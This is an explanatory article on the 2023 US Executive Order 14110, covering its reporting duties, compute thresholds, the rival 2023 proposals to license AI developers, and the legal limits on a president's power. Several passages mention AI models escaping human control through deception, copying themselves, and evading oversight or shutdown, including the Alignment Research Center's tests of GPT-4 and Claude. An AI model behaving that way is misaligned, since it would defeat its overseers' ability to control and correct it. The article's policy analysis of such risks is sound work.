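# Executive Order 14110: why the 2023 US order on AI chose reporting and guidance over licensing

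## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what did it leave voluntary?

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It was his administration's central legal document on AI, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and covers subjects from visas for AI researchers to bias in the software that landlords use to screen tenants. Very little of it placed duties on the companies that build AI. Developers of the largest AI models had to report on them to the government but did not need its permission to train or release them.

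### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written direction from the president to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a report for the US Congress's research service, notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Lawyers nonetheless accept the power as part of the office. George Washington used it to ask the heads of his departments for a clear account of their affairs, and many modern orders are likewise instructions from a president to his own officials.

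An order can also have the force of law, but only if the president draws on a power he already holds, either from Article II of the Constitution or from an act of Congress. A separate report, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, adds that the authority to issue orders does not include the power to carry out policies that the law does not otherwise authorize. A president can therefore set a deadline for the Secretary of Commerce by signing an order, but he needs a statute to put a duty on a private company. To require reports from AI developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. A later president can generally revoke an order, as Richards points out, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of one that rests on power it delegated.

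### From advice to permission

Governments can act on a risky product or activity with more or less force. Guidance is the mildest tool. For example, the Department of Agriculture advises households to cook chicken to 165 degrees Fahrenheit, but nobody checks whether they do. A voluntary commitment adds a public promise. No law requires the big film studios to submit their films for age ratings, but they do so because their own trade association runs the scheme.

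The mildest form of compulsion is a reporting duty, which lets a firm act without permission but requires it to give the government specified information. Banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury but can still complete them. Registration puts a person or an object on an official list before an activity starts, as when a hobbyist registers a drone with the Federal Aviation Administration before flying it. Mandatory testing goes further by requiring checks on the product itself. A company that sells children's toys must first have an accredited laboratory test them, but it doesn't need an agency's approval.

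Under licensing, or pre-approval, an activity is forbidden until a public authority permits it. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new prescription medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The tools overlap in practice, since an agency that can refuse a registration is close to issuing licences, but the scale is good enough to sort the order's main parts.

| Part of the order | Whom it reached | How strongly |
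|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest AI models, section 4.2(a)(i) | Companies developing them or intending to | Binding, through the Secretary of Commerce |
| Reports on large computing clusters, 4.2(a)(ii) | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing one | Binding, through the Secretary of Commerce |
| Rules on foreign cloud customers, 4.2(c) and (d) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Binding only after Commerce had proposed and adopted regulations |
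| Screening of synthetic DNA orders, 4.4(b) | Researchers with federal life-sciences funding | A condition of the money |
| Safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, 4.3(a) | Owners and operators | Guidance first, with agencies to take steps towards a mandate |
| Government use of AI, 10.1 | Federal agencies | Binding on the agencies |
| Technical guidance from NIST, 4.1 | AI developers | Voluntary for firms |
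| Requests to independent regulators, 5.3, 7.3 and 8 | Bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission | Encouragement |

### What developers had to report

Even the binding part of the order relied on an official to impose it. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies "to provide the Federal Government, on an ongoing basis, with information, reports, or records" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). That duty and its numerical limits fit on one of the order's 36 pages. The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024, and the next day Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies were about to begin submitting reports.

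The duty fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable AI model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. To meet the full definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. It also had to be useful across a wide range of contexts, and either perform well at dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it did. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with the underlying abilities met the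 definition even if its developer added safeguards for users.

A company can hardly know before training whether its model will do these things. Until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions, the order used a simpler test. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Experts told Axios for *What's in Biden's AI executive order* that the higher threshold would leave out nearly every AI service then on the market.

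A company above the line had to report on:

- its training activities, ongoing or planned, and the physical and cyber protection of the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and who held the model's weights (the parameters, stored as files that a thief could copy), and how the company protected them;
- how the model performed in red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

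The red-teaming tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: helping non-state actors with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

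Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose only each cluster's existence, location and computing power. This requirement applied to companies, individuals and organizations of any kind, whether or not they were training their own model.

Section 4.2(a) contains no instruction to test and no deadline tied to release. During the interim period, it covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run, so a company that ran none had no results to send. One can read the later stage, with NIST's guidance in place, as an expectation that every developer would test, but the drafters did not require it. Some early accounts made these provisions sound stricter than they were. Axios called "testing requirements" the order's most stringent provision, and Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote that companies must perform safety tests and share the results before releasing a model.

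The order did not make training or release conditional on approval. A company had to disclose a planned training run but could start it without waiting for an answer. The order set no standard that a model had to pass and gave no official the power to delay or block a model. Within two days of the signing, Axios noted that it was unclear what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results. Developers also did not have to give officials the models themselves to examine, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, its note on a 2026 order.

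### A total, not a speed

The 10^26 threshold refers to the total number of operations in a training run, however long the run takes. It is often misreported. An Associated Press story that appeared in both The Star's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024) and KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* gave it as 10^26 operations per second, which KSL spelled out as "100 septillion calculations each second".

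The model threshold is easy to mistake for a speed, because the same section of the order does use a speed for computing clusters. The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their maximum, so a real run would take longer. A threshold of 10^26 operations *per second* would have described a machine a million times faster than the cluster threshold.

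The order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters in operations per second but, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, did not specify a numerical precision. This left the threshold ambiguous, because chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers. The publication guessed that the White House meant the 16-bit figures that AI companies usually quote.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

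The remaining duties for technology firms depended on regulations that had yet to be written. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule for US companies that rent out computing power over the internet. These companies would have to identify the customer and report the training run whenever a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule would cover models that both needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order based this requirement on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

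A second proposal, due within 180 days, would require foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they used to log in. The Secretary could exempt particular resellers, such as those that followed good security practice.

The first regulation was to make US providers cut off any foreign reseller that failed to report its customers' training runs. This came closer to a prohibition than anything in the rules for developers. But the condition applied to reselling a service, and a reseller could meet it by supplying information, without any official judging whether the model was safe to train.

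### Instructions, guidance and encouragement

Most of the order consisted of tasks for federal agencies, with deadlines, and some of the tasks were strict. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises the agencies for the president, had to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards wherever its own use of AI affected people's rights or safety. The safeguards included checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and human review of adverse decisions. Biden asked more of a benefits office using an algorithm than of a company training the most capable model in the country, largely because a president can direct his own agencies without a new statute.

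Two of the order's instructions to agencies would have affected private parties indirectly. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require the researchers they funded to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. Laboratories without federal money did not have to comply. For critical infrastructure such as power and water, the Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, into safety guidelines for operators. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making those guidelines, or suitable portions of them, mandatory. Any mandate would have needed separate action by an agency with authority over the sector.

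NIST's other tasks were to write a companion to that framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), a guide to secure software development, and benchmarks for testing dangerous capabilities. Firms did not have to use this material. Only NIST's red-teaming guidance was tied to a binding duty, because it was to define the tests whose results companies had to report.

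The order asked independent regulators to act but did not require them to. Its definition of "agency" excludes bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the White House, so instructions that "agencies shall" do something did not apply to them. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the order "instructs" the Commission to use its rulemaking power, but under the text the Commission is only "encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate", whether to do so. The order also uses "encouraged" for the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If one of these bodies had acted on the request, the resulting rule could have been fully binding, but each was free to decline.

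The order did require officials to consider stronger measures in a few areas. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, including requirements for safety evaluations. The Department of Health and Human Services was to work out what it would need in order to assess AI-enabled health technology before it reached the market. The Commerce Department was to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download and send the president policy and regulatory recommendations.

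## What licensing schemes for AI were proposed in 2023, and who opposed them?

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, proposals to license AI developers had been circulating for about five months. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Microsoft published its own version nine days later, a group of researchers compared licensing with milder options in July, and two senators proposed a legislative framework based on it in September. IBM and Google preferred to work through existing regulators, and open-source developers argued that licences would let the largest companies dominate the field. None of the proposals was a finished statute, and they differed on what a developer would need permission to do.

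### Altman's revocable licence

OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six months before the hearing. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, along with incentives for companies that complied in full. This wording left much open, since registration need not involve approval.

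Altman was more definite under questioning, as Hendrix recorded in *Transcript* (2023). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what two or three rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman said he would create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licences. Before deployment, a model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham had already pointed out that the agency could put a company out of business by taking away its licence, and Altman had agreed that it should have that power.

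Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was an amount of computing power, which the agency would raise or lower as training methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, though he thought it would be harder to define. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold would face lighter rules. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he intended the scheme for much more powerful systems that might follow, not for the abilities of existing models.

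Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified alongside Sam Altman, proposed a different trigger for licensing. He would have required a safety review, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, before a company released an AI product to something like a hundred million people. The developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus's scheme would not have restricted research, because it required permission only for deployment on a very large scale.

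Senators Richard Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

### Microsoft's plan for models and data centres

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides AI into layers (applications, models and data centres) and assigns different legal duties to each. The company thought existing law would mostly be enough for applications, such as chatbots or hiring tools, but it wanted new legislation, a new agency and licences for "highly capable" models.

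Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the procedure in a speech in Washington. The agency would define which powerful models needed a licence, and developers would have to tell the agency about the testing before deploying such a model, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* The data centres that train and run these models would also need licences (Fortune, 2023), which Altman had not asked for.

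The blueprint is most detailed on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a city's water. The government would decide which of these systems were high-risk. Their developers would have to build in "safety brakes", a way to detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system, and their operators would have to test the brakes regularly. The systems could run only in a licensed data centre. To get the licence, the data centre's operator would have to provide a separate means of intervening in case the brakes failed. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, added that a utility could get a licence for a facility it built itself.

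Microsoft also suggested an executive order, but a much narrower one. Federal agencies buying AI for critical decisions would deal only with vendors who attested that they followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Microsoft left licensing to new legislation.

### A research paper and a Senate framework

The most careful treatment of licensing that year was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that governments need three things: a process for writing safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. Licensing appears only as an option for the third, alongside the milder options of voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that can fine companies for breaking the rules. The paper's many authors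 and their employers did not necessarily all endorse every claim.

A fine punishes a breach that has already happened, while a licence holds the developer back until it has shown that it meets the standard. Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that it complied, and for as long as it continued to do so. A development licence would apply earlier. The developer might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a training run.

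The paper gives practical reasons for considering the earlier check, at the development stage. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also use new models internally and test them on small groups, so the line between development and deployment is blurred, and some models may never reach the public. But the paper reserves licensing for cases where the evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023 could have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risk. For immediate action, the paper suggests that governments encourage standards and consider ways to see more of what developers are doing. The order signed three months later did roughly that and no more, through NIST and the reporting duty.

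Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the May hearing, published a short framework for a law in September. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model, so licensing would have applied to a product already on the market, which Altman had wanted to avoid. Applicants would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit them.

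Hawley had been sceptical of agencies in May and had suggested letting injured people sue instead. Under the framework, the oversight body could enforce the rules and individuals could also sue. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* welcomed many of the framework's principles, though the company hoped it would make more room for AI's opportunities, including better public services.

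### The case for asking first

The main argument for a licence is that some harms are hard to undo. Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that capable models spread fast. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose parameters it shared only with researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. A regulator could fine a company after such a leak but could not recover the copies, so a fine would come too late if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

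Many of the senators reached a similar view from their experience with social media. Section 230 of a 1996 law protected online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and Congress then failed to agree on rules as the platforms grew. Durbin said he did not want to repeat the mistake of leaving a new industry alone to see what happened. This is a reason to act early, but early action could equally mean the lawsuits Hawley suggested rather than a licence. Marcus replied to Hawley that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation, and that litigation can take a decade or more. He did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought them too slow to rely on.

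Support for requiring permission before release extended beyond the companies. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, told Congress that the country needed a licensing regime under which developers could not freely share models above a certain size and capability. Anderljung and colleagues also cite two American polls in which 52 and 70 per cent of respondents favoured a regulator with powers of pre-approval.

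### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Almost every advocate of licensing pointed to industries that governments already license. Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman called the comparison with reactors "a great analogy" when Welch repeated it. Marcus preferred to compare AI with drugs. Smith compared it with elevators and food safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023). Anderljung and colleagues add air travel and banking.

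These comparisons show that licensing is a normal response to serious danger, including danger that arises before a product goes on sale. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. Laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess the security risks and submit to inspection. A licence to develop AI would therefore have some precedent.

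The comparisons are less useful as a guide to how an AI licence would work. A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular condition, and reviewers can look at trials in patients who have it. A general-purpose model isn't limited to a particular use. Hirono noted that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She took this as a reason to go beyond rules for particular uses, but it also makes licensing much harder, because officers would have to judge an open-ended list of uses in advance.

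The nuclear comparison works fairly well for a licence to train an AI model but badly for a licence to release one, at least once the model's parameters are public. Reactor fuel is scarce, physical and traceable. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which includes an appendix comparing computing power with uranium, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that AI chips share some of these qualities. Training a leading model takes a large data centre with thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy.

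### No agreed test

Licensing officers had no standard to apply in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacked "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" for dangerous capabilities. Testers mostly relied on improvised methods such as red-teaming. The researchers wanted tests that were consistent across models, depended less on the tester's judgement, and strongly indicated whether a model had the ability in question. Without such tests, an agency would have had trouble defending its decision to refuse a licence, and granting one might have given the public false confidence.

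Microsoft's blueprint mentions that the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The center concluded that neither model was capable enough to do this. The finding is useful evidence about one danger, but it is far from enough to show that either model is safe in general.

Altman's own answers illustrate the difficulty of deciding which capabilities should trigger a licence. When Ossoff asked him to name them, he first offered to reply later. Pressed, he named the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second might well have covered models then in use, although Altman did not want to license models for what they could already do. Marcus had just told the senators about an early study, not yet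 peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, question whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible, and warn that one regulatory aim can get in the way of another. One reply is to write the standards first and introduce licences later, which is roughly the sequence Anderljung and colleagues recommend. This is a good long-term answer, but it implies that licensing was premature in 2023.

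### Incumbents and open models

Critics also suspected that licensing would benefit the companies asking for it. Compliance costs that a rich company can absorb might be too much for a new one. Critics also worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Hawley thought this usually happened to American agencies, and had for a century. Marcus favoured an agency but raised both dangers, warning that the rules might achieve nothing except to keep out small companies.

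Altman accepted that this could happen. He said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that rules a company like his could handle might crush a smaller one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidizing smaller developers, making former officials wait before they can work for companies they regulated, and including a wide range of interests in rulemaking. These measures would help, but a threshold protects only the companies below it, so a start-up that wanted to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would have to bear the full cost.

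Altman also saw an advantage in having few leading developers, because the government would have fewer to watch. He acknowledged that there were dangers too when Booker, who was worried about corporate concentration, asked about them. Later in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and other laboratory heads of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had its own interest in the debate because it released open models. Neither side's motives settle whether the costs of licensing would have fallen mainly on newcomers, and the 2023 schemes were too vague for anyone to estimate those costs.

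For developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the proposed conditions were a bigger problem than the expense. Marcus wanted an agency that could recall a product, Microsoft wanted companies to know the customers using powerful models for sensitive purposes, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to monitor a released model and update its safeguards. Developers who have published a model's parameters can't withdraw them or see who is using them, as a company can when it runs the model on its own servers.

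Altman's exemption would have helped open projects below the threshold but not a powerful open model above it. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but think it may be prudent to hold back the most dangerous capabilities until developers can show that release is safe. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave feedback on their paper but disagreed strongly with the result. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published the same month, he argued that such controls would concentrate power among those who kept full access to the models. Sastry and colleagues later listed concentration of power among the risks of controlling AI through computing hardware, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. The two sides disagreed about whether a harmful model that nobody can recall is worse than a powerful one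 that only a few companies and governments control, and nobody had evidence in 2023 that could settle the question.

### Who would staff the agency?

Blumenthal, who later proposed an oversight body, warned the witnesses that Congress could set up ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". Kennedy had unintentionally shown the problem earlier in the hearing, when he asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

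Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted existing regulators to oversee the uses of AI in their own fields. Rules would be strictest where the risk to people was greatest, and companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems. She feared that waiting for a new agency would delay action on present harms such as election misinformation. She was not wholly opposed to licensing, and when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, she said that some potentially should.

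Google took a similar position in comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023. It opposed a "Department of AI" and favoured a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which a central body such as NIST would advise each sector's regulators. This approach suits a lending algorithm, because a bank regulator knows more about lending than a general AI agency would. It works less well for a model that might help with a biological weapon, because it is not obvious which sector's regulator would be responsible before release.

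Senator Christopher Coons objected, telling Montgomery that existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they would need. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organization to work full-time on the risks because they were so numerous and the technology changed so quickly. Neither point shows that a new agency could have hired the experts it needed. Anderljung and colleagues treat expertise as a condition for strict enforcement, because an agency that depends on companies to explain the technology is easier to capture.

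### What became of the proposals

Congress enacted none of these schemes. Welch and Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced a bill for a federal commission to oversee digital platforms, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley followed their framework with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

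Supporters of licensing had lost Altman, their best-known witness, before federal pre-release review came back in 2026. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for an agency to license and audit models. He also opposed making companies obtain government approval before release. He had raised a similar concern in 2023, when Welch asked about the perils of an agency. The first one Altman named was slowing American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead.

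## Could a president have required licences without Congress?

Congress had enacted none of the proposed licensing schemes when Biden signed the order, so he could rely only on the Constitution and existing statutes. These let him demand information from AI developers, but they almost certainly did not let him require an American company to get official approval before training a model or releasing it in the United States.

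### What a licence needs from Congress

A licence requirement, like any other duty on a private company, must be authorised by a statute. The Food and Drug Administration gets its power over new drugs from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets its power over reactors from the Atomic Energy Act. No comparable law covered AI models in 2023.

The new agency that Altman proposed would have needed legislation too. Under the Constitution, Congress creates federal offices and appropriates the money to run them. A president can open an office inside an existing department, using funds and powers that Congress has already granted. But that office cannot deny anyone a licence unless a statute lets the department do so.

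### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case on presidential orders issued without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided during the Korean War. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

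Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which ties a president's power to what Congress has done about the matter. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the result is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. A president who acts against Congress's wishes is in the weakest position, with only the powers that belong to the president alone.

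A licence requirement for AI models would have fallen, at best, into this uncertain area. Biden would have had a weak case even there, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, and Truman had lost his case during a war.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) was already in force when Truman seized the mills. It included a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using that power. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the power expire in 1953, along with powers to set prices and wages and to settle labour disputes. Biden therefore relied on a narrower Act than the one Truman had.

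### The "major questions" doctrine

Biden could have claimed that an older statute allowed him to license AI, but recent Supreme Court decisions had made such claims much harder to defend. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges require clear wording from Congress, not just a broad phrase in an old law, before they accept that it gave the executive branch a decision of great economic or political importance.

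The Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power to move electricity generation away from coal. In June 2023, four months before the AI order, the Court used the same reasoning to strike down Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. His lawyers had based that plan on a 2003 law about helping borrowers during wars and national emergencies. A licensing requirement for a whole new industry, based on a 1950 law about defence production, would have been obviously vulnerable to the same reasoning.

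In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) notes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency rules and suggests that they might extend it to executive orders. The distinction would probably have mattered little here, because Biden left it to the Commerce Department to impose the duties on companies.

Mehra also thinks that the reporting duty itself might have been a major question, but her evidence is thin. She gives no figure for the cost of compliance, and she points to the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. Those bills show that AI was actively debated in politics, but not that reports from a few large developers were of great importance.

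### What the Defense Production Act allowed

The order cites the DPA without naming a section. Mehra traces the reporting duty to one of the Act's general provisions, section 705. It lets the president obtain information, require reports, and inspect records and premises to administer or enforce the Act, or to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had long used section 705 to send compulsory questionnaires to manufacturers. One study examined counterfeit electronic parts in military supply chains. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement of another such survey, in which the bureau and the Department of War would ask about 500 manufacturing entities what holds back additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in the defence industry.

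Much of the information Biden wanted, such as details of ownership, security and computing clusters, resembles what these surveys collect. Red-teaming results fit less well, because whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon has little to do with the industry's capacity to supply the armed forces. Biden also wanted ongoing reports, while a survey is normally done once.

Section 705 does not rule out repeated reports, but a company that has answered a survey can carry on with its business. To stop a training run, an official would need the power to refuse permission, and section 705 only gives officials the power to ask for information and carry out inspections.

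### Did even the reports stretch the Act?

Mehra argues that they did. She treats section 705 as a tool for carrying out the rest of the Act, which mainly lets the government have its own orders filled first and finance the production of goods for defence. In her view, Biden collected information to prepare for future regulation because of general worries about bias, jobs and transparency.

Mehra supports this with a history of the Act. Presidents have used it to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and obtain vaccines. Donald Trump followed the same pattern on 22 October 2026, when he invoked it for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply, since the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order.

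Biden's case is better than Mehra allows. The passages she quotes about bias and labelling come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2(a), which contains the reporting duty, has its own stated aim, to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act defines national defence to include critical infrastructure protection, and critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems. Mehra also quotes section 705's words on industry studies, which the government can conduct without a shortage, but she bases her argument on the words about administering the Act.

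Her argument about the purpose of the reports is more persuasive. She argues that a president must show a clear connection between his order and the purposes of the statute, drawing on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision about an order by President Bill Clinton. If officials collected red-teaming results only to decide how to regulate AI later, the connection with defence production would be weak.

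Mehra nonetheless accepts that a president could use the Act to make AI companies disclose security weaknesses, provided he tied the demand to foreign threats. She also suggests requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks by adversaries, which goes further than Biden did. She objects mainly to the reasons Biden gave, and a better-drafted order could have answered much of that objection.

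Charles Blanchard, a partner at the law firm Arnold & Porter and a former general counsel of the US Army and the Air Force, also had doubts. He said in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) that using the Defense Production Act to require disclosure was already "very aggressive" and that developers might challenge it.

### Could the Act stop a dangerous model?

The day after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that the reports would let her department judge whether the companies' precautions were enough. She said the department planned "to hold these companies accountable" but did not say what power it would use.

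Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Henshall he believed that the government would step in if a company reported a dangerous model, and might block its deployment or even order the company to delete it. He argued that the government had recently used the DPA to force companies to make products they did not want to make, and could also use it to force them to stop production.

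Hammond is right about compelled production. In 2020 Trump directed General Motors and other companies to make ventilators, and in 2022 Biden required suppliers of key ingredients to serve baby formula makers before other customers. Both used Title I of the Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, and during the Korean War officials used it to limit civilian use of metals such as copper. A president might conceivably use it to reserve scarce AI chips for defence work, which could delay a company's training run.

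Banning a finished model because it is dangerous would be much harder to justify. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can use Title I only if he finds that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defence. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. A dangerous model doesn't fit this test, because the government would worry that too many people could get it.

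None of the uses of the Act in Mehra's history, from Truman to Biden, kept a product off the market because it was unsafe. When Congress wanted the Act to include a power of prohibition, it added one in a 1988 amendment that lets the president block foreign investments that threaten national security.

Blanchard thought that action against the developer of an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and might well provoke a lawsuit. His reading fits the statute better than Hammond's. A president might still have tried it in an emergency, and judges are often reluctant to overrule a president on national security. Companies could not have dismissed the threat entirely, but an uncertain emergency power is a poor basis for routine licensing.

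### Foreign customers of cloud services

Biden based the rules on cloud services on a statute that does allow prohibitions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It lets a president regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden relied on an existing emergency over cyberattacks, which President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Trump had also used the same emergency in January 2021 for an order about foreign users of American cloud services.

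This is why Biden could threaten to cut off foreign resellers who failed to report. IEEPA gave him no similar power over an American developer that trained a model in its own data centre and sold access to American customers.

### Why developers did not sue

No AI developer appears to have sued over the reporting duty before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court ruled on it. Blanchard had thought a challenge unlikely because almost all the companies the duty could apply to were already voluntarily working with the government on AI safety.

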